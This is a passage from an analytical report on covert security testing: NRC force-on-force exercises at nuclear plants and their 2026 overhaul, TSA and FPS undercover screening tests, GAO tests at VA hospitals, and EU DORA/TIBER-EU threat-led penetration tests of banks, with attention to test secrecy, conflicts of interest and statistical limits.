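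Auditors who watched three inspections for the 2006 report saw that the exercises could still expose serious problems. At one site with impressive-looking defences, some or all of the attackers got inside the protected area in each of three exercises and reached their targets in two. Faulty laser equipment and poorly trained referees left it unclear whether the guards had "killed" them first. Inspectors stayed until the plant had installed extra equipment, and the NRC ordered a second inspection. The company told the auditors that it spent $37 million in the six months between the inspections. It raised guard posts that had stood at ground level, demolished buildings that could hide attackers and put more guards inside. The guards defeated the mock attackers in the second inspection.

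The documents for that plant would have shown cameras, an intrusion alarm, bullet-resistant posts and a vehicle barrier, much like those at other sites. People had to move through the site to discover that these parts didn't work together.

Some of the remaining weaknesses involved the secrecy of the tests. During a safety walk before one exercise, an employee made motions that may have revealed the attackers' targets to the guards. In another inspection, guards could watch the attackers take up their positions inside the fence. Many people had access to each scenario after signing a nondisclosure form. The exercises that GAO observed followed the same pattern of day and night attacks, and the attackers usually moved soon after the agreed window opened, so a plant could learn what to expect by sending an observer to another plant's inspection. NRC officials replied that the attackers sometimes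 wait longer and that the agency had tightened the procedure for safety walks.

### The record since 2018

The NRC conducted 33 exercises in 2025 during 18 inspections, one of them at a factory that handles highly enriched uranium. It rated 30 effective, 1 marginal and 2 ineffective. It cancelled 3 more, 2 because of bad weather and 1 because of a lapse in government funding. From 2018 to 2025, the NRC rated eight exercises ineffective, between zero and two each year.

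These figures suggest that security has improved since the 1990s. The two losses in 2025 were at no more than 11% of the inspected sites, compared with 47% in Lyman's count for 1998. The tests are also more difficult for the guards now, because the attackers are better trained and their lasers make cheating harder. Lyman accepts that security has improved significantly, but estimates that 5 to 10% of plants still fail each year. Eight losses in eight years are consistent with the lower end of his range if the NRC inspected about as many sites in the other years as in 2025.

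The improvement may be partly practice at the test, because plants have now been through seven three-year cycles with much the same format. The sample is also small, so a loss rate of 2 in 33 is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 20%, by the exact method used earlier for airport checkpoints. The evidence for a single plant is weaker still, since two wins in a row support only a win rate of at least 22%.

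The NRC rated all eight losses "Green", its lowest grade, for findings of very low security significance. A Green finding means that the NRC takes no further action once the plant has corrected the problem. It does not mean that the guards only narrowly lost, because in all eight exercises the attackers destroyed everything they needed to destroy to cause serious damage to the reactor or the spent fuel.

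It is harder to show that exercises find more than other inspections do. In 2025 the 18 exercise inspections produced 5 findings, while 53 reviews of security plan changes, 27 of security training and 22 of target sets produced none. But the NRC's nominal time for an exercise inspection is 393 hours, compared with 7 for a review of plan changes. At the nominal times, the exercises took about 7,000 hours in total and the three kinds of review about 1,300. The exercises produced one finding per 1,400 hours, and at that rate the reviews would have produced about one, so their lack of findings is only weak evidence that exercises find more for the time spent.

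The argument for exercises is that they reveal problems that a review of documents would not. For example, NRC observers have told plants to change how their guards move and identify targets, because guards risked shooting each other.

### The 2026 decision

The NRC had been reducing its own part in the programme for years. It ran three exercises at each plant per cycle until 2014, then two. From January 2026 it ran one and observed another that the plant ran itself. In an executive order in May 2025, President Trump told the agency to cut unnecessary burdens on industry. That July the NEI asked the NRC to stop running exercises at operating plants.

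In *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), the staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed going back to two exercises per visit and no longer observing the exercises that plants run themselves. They argued that a single exercise may end quickly, test only one narrow line of attack and leave most of the guards with little to do. They also proposed dropping the ratings and letting plants write scenarios. The NRC would still choose the targets, the directions of attack and the attackers' capabilities, and would approve the finished scenarios.

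The commissioners went further, according to the NRC's decision memorandum, *Staff Requirements* (2026). They approved giving plants a role in writing scenarios and ending the ratings, but kept one exercise per inspection instead of two. After the 2026–2028 cycle, plants will conduct that single exercise themselves while the NRC observes. The staff must present a transition plan by June 2028, including how to manage without the NRC's laser equipment and attacking teams. If plants' performance declines significantly, the agency is to adjust its oversight promptly.

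The staff announced two other changes that needed no vote. The first is a scoring system, drafted by the industry, that caps how many of the design basis threat's features a scenario can combine. The second ends live testing of some tactics that are hard to simulate fairly, such as entering through "unattended openings", narrow passages that cross a security boundary. Inspectors will check those routes in other ways. The complaint about unfair simulation is plausible, but a real attacker could use these openings, and a route that nobody attacks in exercises can stay weak for years.

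### The case for letting plants run the exercises

The staff's main complaint about the old system was that it rewarded winning. Simulations and time-outs can skew an exercise's result, but a loss still counted as a violation, so plants had a reason to dispute every detail of the scenario during the two-week gap. Without the labels "effective" and "ineffective", the staff expect both sides to concentrate on finding and correcting weaknesses. They already use a similar approach for emergency drills, where the plant develops the scenario and has to identify its own mistakes.

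In the industry magazine Nuclear News' article *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), Jeremy Groom, acting director of the NRC's Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, gave another reason. He said that involving plants should make scenarios more realistic because plant staff know their buildings better than the agency does. He said the NRC would still pick the target.

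He has a point about knowledge. The best attacks on any security system tend to come from people who know it well, and the staff hope that plants will explore conditions that earlier exercises never tested. But if a plant's security manager knows of a gap in the fence and builds the exercise around it, the plant then has to pay to close it, which could cost millions of dollars. The manager could instead choose another route, and nobody outside the plant would notice.

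Older data on how well plants report their own problems are discouraging. From 2000 to 2002, only 4 of the 104 reactors reported security problems serious enough for the NRC to follow up, while NRC inspectors recorded 72 security violations in 2000 and 2001. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because plants had to report only the most serious problems. GAO noted that the plants had failed to identify the serious cases it described, including the sleeping guard.

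In 2025, 22 inspections in which the NRC reviewed a plant's defence strategy and watched the plant's own exercise produced 6 findings. That is almost the same rate as the 5 findings from 18 exercises that the NRC ran, which is some evidence for the reform. The details are secret, however, and some of the 6 may concern training records or procedures rather than the exercise itself.

### The objections

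The NRC's staff listed drawbacks of their own proposal. The quality of scenarios could vary from plant to plant, and the NRC and the plants might disagree over whether to approve them. People might doubt that the oversight was independent, because plants would help design their own tests. They might also think that plants had less reason to fix what went wrong, because losses would no longer count as violations. The scoring cap could give the impression that exercises do not cover the full threat.

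The staff describe most of these as problems of perception, which understates them, because a test is less independent when the plant writes its own scenario, whether or not anybody notices. The staff were also assessing a milder change, in which the NRC would still have run the exercise with outside attackers.

Dropping the ratings will also make it harder to tell whether performance has declined, which is when the commissioners want oversight to increase. The staff acknowledged that the annual report to Congress would need a new format, because the agency would no longer decide who won. The yearly count of losses, which has ranged from zero to two, will then end.

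The NRC could have dropped the ratings to calm the disputes and still sent its own mock attackers, which is close to what the staff proposed. The complaint about a win-or-lose mindset is therefore no reason to end NRC-run exercises.

Lyman objects mainly to the second. In April 2026 he compared the planned exercises to professional wrestling, with plant managers and staff staging the show and the NRC as a passive spectator, according to Habertürk's *ABD'de nükleer santrallerde komando tarzı güvenlik tatbikatları kaldırılıyor*, a Turkish press report. He also argued that the change would make it harder to comply with conflict-of-interest law. In his September article he called the industry's request "legally dubious".

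Section 170D of the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress added in 2005, requires the NRC to conduct security evaluations that include force-on-force exercises at least every three years. The exercises must simulate the design basis threat as far as practicable, and the NRC must "mitigate any potential conflict of interest that could influence the results" as it considers necessary and appropriate.

The NRC has a reasonable answer to one version of Lyman's objection. The passage requires the agency to conduct the evaluation, but does not plainly require it to conduct the exercise that is part of that evaluation. The NRC could claim to be evaluating a plant when it observes and assesses an exercise run by the plant.

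The conflict-of-interest clause is harder to get around. NRC staff listed the three safeguards they use to meet it: an independent attacking force, standard equipment supplied by the NRC, and scenarios written by the NRC. They said that none of these applies when the NRC observes a plant's own exercise. The plan for 2029 therefore removes all three, though the transition plan could supply new ones. The words "as the Commission determines" leave the agency a good deal of discretion, and a court might defer to it, but the agency would have to explain what has replaced the safeguards.

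The regulator's explanation so far, as Habertürk reported, is that replacing the pass-or-fail test with a training exercise will greatly reduce worries about conflicts of interest. This is partly true, since a plant has less reason to rig a test it cannot fail. But such an exercise also gives the public and Congress little evidence that the plant is secure, and the plant would still have a financial reason to avoid discovering a weakness that costs $37 million to fix.

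By September 2026, Lyman had reported that the NRC had also cut some routine security inspections by more than half, given some of the work to resident inspectors without specialised security training, and abolished the office in charge of nuclear security. A proposed rule would change the definition of sabotage. By his reading, terrorists could cause a meltdown as severe as the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island without the NRC counting it as radiological sabotage, as long as projected radiation doses to the public stayed within the agency's limits. If the final rule allows that, a plant could meet the standard even if its guards lost the target set that today's exercises require them to protect.

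## Covert tests at airport checkpoints and federal buildings

Unlike guards at nuclear plants, airport screeners are not told about a test until it is over. An undercover tester joins the queue at a TSA checkpoint with a gun or a simulated bomb on his body or in his bag. Covert tests are easier to arrange at airports than at nuclear plants because the bomb is a dummy and the screeners are unarmed. The TSA runs thousands of them a year. The inspector general of its parent department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), also runs some as an outside check on the TSA.

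### How the TSA keeps a test covert

The TSA's Inspection office takes the most care over secrecy. GAO auditors watched its tests for their 2019 audit. Headquarters specialists in explosives, physical security and intelligence build every item the testers carry. Each item is hidden the same way every time, so a difference between two airports is more likely to come from the screening than from the packing. Each tester has a detailed cover story for the trip. The office picks airports at random and bars testers from returning to the same one within a set period. Before 2016, some testers had worked the same airports repeatedly, so screeners could have come to recognise them.

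The team tells the airport's federal security director, the senior TSA official there, only just before the first test. The TSA also alerts the local police, presumably because an officer who thought the fake bomb was real might shoot.

The team then tests several checkpoints at once and leaves after one round, because screeners who have been tested warn the others. After each test, the testers meet with the screeners and their supervisor to discuss what the screeners caught or missed and go over the correct procedure. The meeting is useful training, but it also lets the screeners know that testers are in the building.

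Testers also record details such as when they entered the checkpoint, whether the X-ray operator stopped the belt to look at the bag, and the brand of the machine. These details help show whether a screener who missed a test item had looked at the bag.

This care makes the tests slow. Inspection ran six scenarios on passenger and baggage screening in fiscal years 2016 and 2017, and had finished analysing only two of them when GAO reviewed the work. The TSA's Security Operations office tested far more often but checked only whether screeners followed the standard procedures. Inspection also tests the machines and the procedures, so it can find weaknesses that a screener would miss even when following the rules.

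### The inspector general's results, leaked and official

The best-known figures on airport screening come from leaks. In the 2015 tests discussed earlier, the inspector general's testers reportedly got 67 of 70 items through. In 2017, news reports citing an unnamed source put the failure rate in a new round of tests at about 80%.

The official account gives no numerical results because the TSA classifies them. In *TSA*, his testimony to a House committee as DHS inspector general, Roth (2015) said that his office ran multiple tests at eight airports of different sizes, some with private screeners. He called the results "disappointing and troubling" and said they were consistent across all the airports. The failures involved equipment, procedures and human error, and his auditors found some layers of security "simply missing". GAO has said publicly only that the inspector general's 2017 tests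 identified deficiencies in screener performance.

Roth's words fit a failure rate of 96%, but they would also fit 60%, so they support the leaked figure only loosely. If the leak is accurate, the three catches happened at no more than three of the eight airports, so at least five caught nothing. This agrees with his remark about consistency and makes the earlier estimate of a 1% to 12% detection rate more credible, because that estimate would be misleading if one or two bad airports had produced most of the misses.

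The testers were auditors with no special knowledge or training, so screeners who missed their hidden items would probably also miss items hidden by a trained attacker. Catching the auditors' items would have been much less informative, since a more skilled attacker might still have got through.

The two leaks suggest that the detection rate rose from about 4% in 2015 to about 20% in 2017. The 2017 figure is above the top of the range for 2015, so the rise is probably more than chance. But the public doesn't know how many attempts the testers made in 2017 or what they carried, and the items may simply have been easier to find.

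### The contractor who repeated the local tests

For years, TSA staff at each airport organised most of the covert tests of its screeners. By 2015, TSA headquarters had begun to doubt the results because some airports recorded much higher detection rates than others on the same tests. It hired a contractor to run the same type of test at 40 airports, then compared the results with those local staff had recorded there earlier.

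A 2016 GAO audit of screener training and testing reported that a contractor's results differed from earlier results at most of the 40 airports. TSA officials told the auditors that screeners had done worse in the contractor's tests, so the earlier pass rates were probably too high. The size of the gap is classified.

This comparison is more telling than the inspector general's results because it covers the same type of test at the same airports with different testers. It wasn't a clean experiment, since the contractor's tests came after the local ones. But DHS ordered the TSA to retrain every screener in June 2015, and the contractor finished its first round that October, so any effect of the retraining should have improved the later results. The published account also doesn't rule out that the contractor's testers were better at hiding things.

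TSA officials thought the more likely explanation was that the local tests had not stayed secret. Officials at 7 of the 10 airports that GAO contacted had trouble finding testers whom the screeners wouldn't recognise. One airport relied on whichever state and local government employees and border officers were available. A smaller airport used new hires and people from the National Guard, the Federal Aviation Administration and the FBI.

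If leaks caused the gap, they also distorted comparisons between airports. An airport with good screeners and secret tests could have recorded a lower pass rate than one with poor screeners who knew the testers by sight. A manager who compared the two rates would then have sent extra training to the airport with the better screeners.

The TSA extended the contract by six months and reported that the gap had narrowed. It credited better communication with the local directors about the contractor's findings. Local tests may have become more secret, or screeners may have learned to spot the contractor's testers, which would have raised the contractor's results towards the local ones. Without the rates, nobody outside the government can tell which happened.

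### Headquarters teams and local teams

The TSA then replaced the contractor with teams from headquarters, made up of about 30 screeners and supervisors who travelled to airports each week. These testers were strangers to the airports but still worked for the TSA, so they were less independent than the contractor. The TSA also told local staff to vary the hours and dates of their own tests and not to recruit testers from the airport being tested.

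GAO found that headquarters teams still recorded lower detection rates than local staff did in checkpoint tests, but not in tests of checked baggage.

The agreement on checked baggage is a clue to the cause of the gap at checkpoints. Local teams built their own test bags for both checkpoint and checked-baggage tests, so if badly made bags explained the gap, they should have produced one for checked baggage too. Leaks would affect the two differently. A checkpoint screener who knows that a test is under way can search more carefully, but a tip-off has no effect on the automatic machine that does much of the screening of checked bags and sounds the alarm itself.

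GAO's auditors learned of two ways screeners could tell that a test was under way. At one airport, the official in charge of local testing stood at the checkpoint during the tests, which staff said was routine. At another, a screener told the auditors that officers often recognised a test because the same bag kept coming through.

Starting in fiscal year 2018, the TSA included the size of the gap between local and headquarters test results in airport directors' annual evaluations. This gives directors a reason to stop leaks in the local tests. But they could also close the gap by telling staff when the headquarters team was coming, so they could be rewarded for matching results even if neither result was accurate.

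Meanwhile, the TSA was reporting the local teams' detection rates to the White House Office of Management and Budget every quarter as its measure of how often screeners find weapons and bombs. The officials who oversee the TSA's budget were therefore getting the more flattering figure. In October 2018 the TSA told the office that it was reviewing the quality of those results.

After that review, the TSA concluded that neither the headquarters results nor the local ones were reliable enough for national analysis, according to GAO. It stopped using headquarters tests as a quality check in December 2018. In March 2020 it introduced Index Testing, a programme that tracks detection rates for certain items over time at selected airports. The headquarters rates from 2017 and 2018 are therefore not a firm estimate of how well screeners did, though they are probably closer to the truth than the local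 ones.

### Finding out why screeners fail

After each failure, Security Operations' testers had to choose one of three causes: the screener didn't know what to do, did it incorrectly, or didn't think the step was important enough. Managers need the cause as well as the detection rate to decide what to fix, since more instruction won't help a screener who knows the step and skips it.

Testers often came close to guessing when they chose a cause. The headquarters testers that GAO observed said they picked one particular cause by default once they had ruled out the other two. A 2017 evaluation by DHS scientists had already found that testers weren't clear about what the categories meant. The TSA began writing better guidance but suspended the work in 2018 while it moved the testing programme to Inspection.

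Careful analysis of test failures could still lead to a fix. In early 2016 the TSA studied covert test results from its own teams and the inspector general and found that X-ray operators struggled to judge certain kinds of object in the time they had. It piloted a procedure in which passengers take any electronic device larger than a mobile phone out of their bags and put it in a bin. Detection improved in the pilot, and by September 2018 the TSA had introduced the procedure nationwide, making it one of the few visible results of covert testing.

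### Nine weaknesses and no deadlines

One office could design and test the laptop rule. Fixing many of the weaknesses that covert tests expose requires several offices to cooperate, and the TSA was much slower to fix those. In 2015 it set up a central process to assign responsibility for fixing each one. By September 2018 Inspection had submitted nine weaknesses to this process, three of them directly about checkpoint or baggage screening.

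| Position in September 2018 | Weaknesses |
|---|---|
| Closed, after an office changed its own policies | 1 |
| Had an owner and repairs in progress | 3 |
| Had an owner but no repairs in progress | 2 |
| Had waited 4 to 7 months for an owner, which the TSA assigned that month | 3 |

GAO concluded that the process had not itself resolved any of the nine. The TSA closed one after two years, and the other eight had been open for between four months and two and a half years.

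TSA officials said that some fixes need new technology or the agreement of several offices, and that Inspection helps to put interim measures in place. For example, it worked on guidance for explosives specialists who had been using screening equipment incorrectly to clear passengers. Turnover had also delayed some fixes. One had stalled for more than two years, partly because the agency's leaders changed in 2016, and another had stalled for as long because of staff changes in the responsible office. The process had no deadlines that would have required new officials to resume the work.

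The 2016 audit found that the TSA sent local directors recommendations after each six-month round of testing but neither required them to act nor checked whether they had. After GAO objected, headquarters began monitoring improvement plans for each airport.

Roth described the same habit in 2015, when he told Congress that his office had reported such problems for years without the TSA acknowledging that it needed to correct them. His auditors tested checked-baggage screening in 2014 and found that it had not improved since their 2009 report, even though the government had spent more than $550 million on it in between. Covert tests of scanners in 2011 and of doors to secure areas in 2012 also found significant weaknesses.

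The response in 2015 was much quicker. According to Roth, the secretary of homeland security summoned the TSA's leaders within 24 hours of receiving the first results and ordered a plan to correct the failures.

The TSA also agreed to all nine recommendations in the 2019 audit, two of which were to set deadlines and have someone enforce them. GAO has closed as implemented the recommendation that the TSA document how it chooses scenarios, and it describes action on at least five others. In April 2019, for instance, the TSA introduced a new method for choosing local test scenarios that draws on its risk assessments. In February 2020, it launched an internal website where airports can share good testing practices.

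### The report on shoes

On 8 July 2025 DHS ended the rule that made most passengers take off their shoes at checkpoints, saying that new technology and several layers of security would keep flights safe. The inspector general then sent undercover testers to checkpoints and found serious weaknesses.

His findings are known only indirectly. WTOP News' *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its ‘shoes-on’ policy* (2026), which carries reporting by CBS News, says the classified report found that the TSA's scanners could not screen shoes effectively. Senator Tammy Duckworth wrote in a letter to the TSA that the same investigation had found a new vulnerability. No detection rate has become public.

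CBS News' *A security warning, buried* describes official letters in which the DHS inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, complained that the department had classified a key finding Top Secret and limited it to 13 people. They were three members of Congress, two of his own staff, seven DHS employees and one person in the president's office. The TSA's leaders were not among them, so the agency that had to fix the problem could not see the finding.

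DHS imposed the limit on 18 September 2025, about ten weeks after the shoe rule changed. The inspector general had therefore tested the new policy early enough for the department to reverse it before passengers got used to it. He issued the final report on 1 November. The department had 90 days, until the end of January 2026, to say whether it agreed and what it would do. He wrote in December, February and March to ask for a response.

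Kristi Noem, then the secretary of homeland security, told Congress that the department had already carried out every recommendation. On 4 March Cuffari wrote that he had received no written or oral evidence of this. CBS News' *Noem and DHS watchdog feuding over classified airport security risk report* adds that GAO could not obtain the report for its own review either, according to Senator Chuck Grassley. On 3 April, after Noem had left office, Duckworth demanded that the TSA bring back the shoe rule and argued that missing the 90-day deadline had broken federal law.

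It makes sense to keep such results secret, because a published list of what scanners miss would help terrorists. Roth thought the TSA was right to classify the results of his 2015 tests. But those results reached the TSA's leaders at once, whereas in 2025 the department withheld a finding from the people who ran the scanners. An overseer planning covert tests should therefore decide in advance who will receive the findings, and make sure the tested organisation's leaders cannot keep them from the staff who would fix the problems.

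### Guards at federal buildings

Tests of the contract guards who screen visitors to US government buildings are easier to assess because GAO published the results. The Federal Protective Service (FPS), another part of DHS, oversees about 13,000 of these guards. In 2024 GAO's investigators carried a bag containing a baton, pepper spray or a multi-tool with a knife into 14 buildings that house public offices such as Social Security branches. GAO's *Federal Protective Service* (2025) reports that guards found the item in 14 of 27 tests.

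The 14 catches in 27 attempts are compatible with a true detection rate of about 32% to 71%, by the exact method used earlier for the airport tests. This range applies only to buildings like these, because GAO did not choose them at random or claim that they represented other buildings.

The FPS's own tests had similar results, with guards missing the item in about half of 488 covert tests from 2020 to 2023. Unlike the TSA's local tests, they were no more flattering than GAO's. One possible reason is that the guards work for private companies, so FPS testers have less to lose from a failure than airport staff do when they test their own screeners. The agreement could also be partly luck, given how few tests GAO ran and how poor the FPS's records were.

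GAO's auditors had to discard 41 of the 529 records, some because the description didn't support the stated result. Others were inconsistent, with similar outcomes recorded as a pass in one and a fail in another. More than 80% of the 488 usable records listed "human factor" as the reason for failure, even where the description pointed to faulty equipment or to a guard who had found the item but not told anyone. The FPS, like the TSA, knew roughly how often its guards failed but had little reliable information about why.

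The FPS could also point to more than 750,000 prohibited items that its guards found over the same four years, but that count doesn't show how many items they missed. If guards find half of what people bring in, they missed about as many items as they found. The true number could be higher or lower, because most visitors with a pocketknife aren't trying to hide it. Measuring the detection rate requires a test in which somebody knows what was in the bag.

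Guards did worse in earlier tests. In 2009 GAO investigators carried bomb parts into federal buildings without any guard noticing, and in 2010 GAO reported that guards had found the test item in 18 of 53 tests (34%) run by the FPS itself. The rise to about half may be a real improvement, but the items varied, and the FPS has used standard test kits in all its regions only since 2022.

DHS accepted GAO's recommendations to collect better data on its covert tests and use them to improve the guards' performance. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted 402 to 0 for a bill that would make the FPS standardise how it collects and analyses test results, according to Government Executive (2025). The bill would also require the guards' employers to retrain any guard who fails a test.

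### Hospitals with nothing to catch a knife

Government Executive's *VA security personnel aren’t detecting knives or booze* (2026) reports that in GAO's covert tests of medical centres run by the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), staff at all 30 locations failed to detect a multi-tool with a prohibited knife blade.

These 30 misses differ in kind from a miss at an airport. Only two of the buildings had metal detectors, so the other 28 lacked the control that would normally find a knife. That is a weakness of design, and a visitor could have found it by counting the metal detectors, without smuggling anything in. The two buildings with metal detectors had failures of operation. In one, the detector wasn't in use. In the other, the smuggled device set off the alarm and the officers did nothing, which no inspection of the equipment would have shown.

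One investigator sat in waiting rooms drinking from a bottle that appeared to contain alcohol. In 25 of 26 tests, staff didn't notice or didn't respond, although guards were nearby in more than a quarter of the cases. Investigators also entered areas closed to the public, such as offices, treatment rooms and a blood-draw laboratory, at 8 of 16 facilities.

A hospital may reasonably decide not to search its patients. About 98% of the crimes that VA police reported in fiscal years 2024 and 2025 were nonviolent, and metal detectors need staff, but 58% of VA medical facilities said they lacked staff. GAO criticized the VA for not consistently recording why it made such choices or measuring whether its protective measures worked. Without that record, an overseer can't tell whether a facility lacks metal detectors by choice or by mistake. GAO recommended in 2018 that the VA adopt the federal security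 standard that requires this recording and measuring, and repeated the recommendation in 2026.

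## Covert attacks on banks' systems required by financial supervisors

European supervisors require banks to arrange attacks on their own systems and hide them from their own security staff, while the supervisors check each step. They involve the bank because breaking into its payment systems takes months and a mistake could stop real payments, whereas a tester can carry a fake bomb up to an airport checkpoint in a few minutes without the airport's help. These rules are probably the most developed legal regime for covert tests of private companies' live systems.

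The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires large financial firms to carry out "threat-led penetration testing" at least every three years. An ordinary penetration test looks for technical flaws, often in one system at a time. In a threat-led test, the testers copy the methods of the criminals or hostile states most likely to attack that firm, and they target its staff and procedures as well as its computers.

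The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the procedure. It closely follows TIBER-EU, a framework for such attacks that the European Central Bank (ECB) and its partners revised in 2025 to match the new law. The revised text, the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), serves as a handbook for the compulsory tests. In Britain, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority run a similar programme, CBEST, which turned ten in 2024, according to the Bank of England's *2024 CBEST thematic* (2024).

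### Which firms, and how often

The supervisor decides which firms must undergo a test. By default, these include banks that regulators class as systemically important, payment firms that handled more than €150 billion in each of the past two years, the biggest exchanges and insurers, and all clearing houses and securities depositories. The supervisor can excuse a firm if a test would not be worthwhile, and it can add others. For the most significant banks, the ECB is the testing authority, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide*.

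With a three-year cycle, security staff who have just been through a test can guess that the next one is a couple of years away. This matters less for a bank than for the fish vendors in Chile, because banks also face real attacks, so staff can't safely ignore an alarm. DORA lets the authority shorten or lengthen a firm's interval according to its risks, which would make the date harder to guess.

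| Step | Time allowed | What the authority does |
|---|---|---|
| Project plan, code name, head of the control team | 3 months from notice | Validates them |
| Scope of the test | 6 months from notice | Approves it |
| Threat-intelligence report | Usually 4 to 6 weeks | Approves it |
| Attack plan | Usually 2 to 3 weeks | Approves it |
| Attack | At least 12 weeks | Receives weekly reports |
| Attackers' and defenders' reports, joint replay | 10 weeks from the end of the attack | Checks that the reports are complete |
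| Summary of findings and repair plan | 8 weeks from the authority's acceptance of the reports | Approves the summary |
| Attestation | No fixed limit | Issues it |

A bank that takes the full six months to prepare and runs the shortest permitted attack needs 62 to 65 weeks to complete the process, plus the time the authority spends checking the reports. The process takes up about 40% of a three-year cycle, and the attackers are active for about 8% of the cycle.

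### The people who know

The test begins with a written notice to a contact at the bank, who starts putting together the control team. The European Commission wants the team to be as small as possible, but with members senior enough to reach the board. The ECB adds that somebody on the team must be able to hear about every alarm the security staff raise.

Outside the control team, only the board, the testers, the threat-intelligence provider and the authority may know about the test. All of them should refer to it by its code name. The control team must consult the authority's test managers, the officials assigned to follow the test, before it tells any of the defenders about it.

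Because the board knows about it, the test measures the staff and not senior managers. The bank also has months to prepare. Patching its servers in that time improves security for longer than the extra guards at some American nuclear plants did, but the test will then overstate how secure the bank was before it received notice.

### Planning the attack

The bank first lists its critical or important functions, meaning those whose failure would seriously damage its finances, its services or its ability to meet the conditions of its licence. It then chooses which of them to test and must explain each omission. The board must approve the choice before it goes to the authority. For every system that supports a chosen function, the control team sets at least one "flag", an objective for the attackers such as reaching or altering particular data.

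A threat-intelligence provider, which must be an outside company, then studies who might attack the bank and what they would find. Its staff look for leaked passwords, web addresses that customers could mistake for the bank's, employees' posts that would help an attacker, and sometimes ways into the buildings. They propose several scenarios, and the head of the control team picks at least three. Together, the scenarios must include a service interruption, data corruption and a leak of confidential information.

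A bank can choose to include one scenario based on an attack that nobody has yet carried out. This helps to cover weak routes that past attackers never tried.

### Twelve weeks on live systems

The testers attack the systems the bank uses every day. They might trick an employee into revealing a password, use it to get into one computer, then move from machine to machine until they reach a flag. The ECB expects testers who meet an obstacle to depart from their plan and look for another way round, as a capable criminal would.

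The bank's contract with the testers should also forbid some tactics that a real criminal would try, including blackmailing, threatening or bribing employees. Testers can act as a malicious insider but can't try to recruit one, so the test doesn't measure how many employees would accept a bribe.

If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a login or information about the network, if the test managers approve. The ECB reasons that a real attacker may have months to prepare and no ethical limits, so a little help makes up for the testers' shorter time. It advises against leg-ups that hand over a flag directly or switch off a security control.

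When a bank keeps the testers out, the control team can give them a leg-up by letting them in, to find out whether anyone notices them there. The test then reaches the inner defences, which the nuclear exercises leave untested when the guards stop the attackers at the outer fence. But a flag captured this way does not prove that an outsider could have reached it alone. Readers of the results need to know what help the testers had, and the rules require the testers to record it.

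### When the defenders notice

A defender may eventually spot the testers. The control team must then stop the alarm from reaching the police or other outsiders, who would waste time on an attack that isn't real. It also proposes a way to continue without revealing the test, and the test managers must approve the proposal.

The test can show that an analyst noticed an intruder and told her manager, but not fully whether the bank would have shut down the right systems and warned the right people. The control team sensibly steps in before that happens.

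If a test cannot continue any other way, the authority can let the testers and defenders finish it together. One method is "catch and release", in which the defenders catch the testers, who then resume the attack. The weeks spent working together count towards the 12-week minimum, so a test can meet that minimum even if part of it was not covert.

The head of the control team can suspend the test if it threatens data, property or important services, at the bank or elsewhere in the financial system. The ECB also lists the discovery of a genuine break-in as a possible reason. Test managers can withdraw recognition from a test if somebody breaks its secrecy or cheats, or if the work is poor. The bank may still finish the test for its own benefit, but it won't receive the attestation, so it has a reason to keep the test secret.

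Even a perfect result is weak statistical evidence. If the defenders catch the testers in all three scenarios, the formula used earlier for runs of passes gives a lower bound of only 37% on their detection rate. The evidence is weaker than that bound suggests, because the same testers attack the same defenders each time, so the results aren't independent.

### Replay, repairs and the attestation

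After the attack, the head of the control team tells the defenders that it was a test. The testers write a report on which flags they reached and missed, which methods worked and why, and what help they received. The defenders then go through the report step by step, listing what they detected and the log entries that prove it. The two sides replay the attack together and hold a joint exercise, which can explore attacks the testers didn't have time for.

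By comparing the attackers' record with the bank's logs, the testers and the bank can work out whether an alarm never sounded, sounded but went unread, or reached someone who dismissed it. Each failure needs a different repair, so this tells the bank much more than a pass or a fail would. It is also a firmer diagnosis than the TSA's testers could usually give.

For every finding, the repair plan must give the root cause, the proposed fix, its expected completion date, the staff responsible and the risk of not fixing it. The TSA's process lacked such dates. However, the Commission's standards don't require the testers to retest the repaired control. DORA requires the bank to set up its own procedures for checking that it has fixed everything, so three years may pass before an outsider attacks the same control again.

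Finally, the authority issues an attestation, which certifies that the bank carried out the test according to the rules, so that authorities in other EU countries can accept the test instead of ordering their own. It gives the dates, the functions in scope, the length of the attack and whether the bank used its own staff as testers, among other details. It does not have to include how many flags the testers captured or whether anyone noticed the attack, and a bank that did badly can still receive one.

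The ECB describes the test as a way to learn, with no pass or fail. The American nuclear regulator has dropped its ratings for a similar reason. Unlike that regulator, the financial authority still receives a summary of the captured flags, the detections and the leg-ups, from a test whose plan it approved. An outsider who sees only the attestation can tell that a serious test took place, but not whether the bank is secure.

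### Who hires the attackers

The most serious objection to the regime is that the bank commissions the test. It chooses and pays the testers and the threat-intelligence provider, proposes the scope and selects the scenarios. A security chief who knows about an embarrassing weakness could steer the test away from it, and testers who want the next contract have little reason to object.

The bank can't sign a contract with a provider if the authority thinks the provider falls short of the requirements. A team of outside testers needs a manager with at least five years' experience, two more testers with at least two years each, and five references from earlier work. The authority also approves the scope, the threat report and the attack plan, and test managers must agree to later changes.

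DORA forbids the most significant banks to use their own staff as testers. Other firms may do so with the authority's approval, but must bring in outsiders for every third test. A mixed team counts as in-house, so a firm can't satisfy the rule by adding one consultant. In-house testers must have worked for the firm or its group for the past 12 months. The ECB is stricter than the law and accepts in-house testers only in exceptional circumstances, partly because they know what the bank's alarms can detect.

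Testers want repeat business, and the British regulators address this in the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic*, published in January 2026. They strongly encourage firms to change providers between tests and promise closer scrutiny of those that don't. Neither DORA's articles on testing nor the Commission's standards include such a rule, although it would be easy to add.

These checks should work well against an incompetent or lazy test. They are weaker against a bank that quietly leaves something out, because the authority starts from the bank's own list of functions and systems. The testers reduce this risk, since they can enter through any part of the bank's network and may find a weakness that nobody mentioned.

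### Cost and damage

The tests are expensive. The smallest permitted outside team, working full time through the shortest permitted attack, needs 36 person-weeks, not counting planning, threat intelligence or the bank's own staff time. The ECB gives cost as a reason for testing only every three years. The Commission tells authorities to limit the tests to firms where they are justified. Banks that depend on the same technology supplier can share a test. Contracts with suppliers of critical services must oblige them to cooperate, so a bank can't avoid a test by outsourcing the system.

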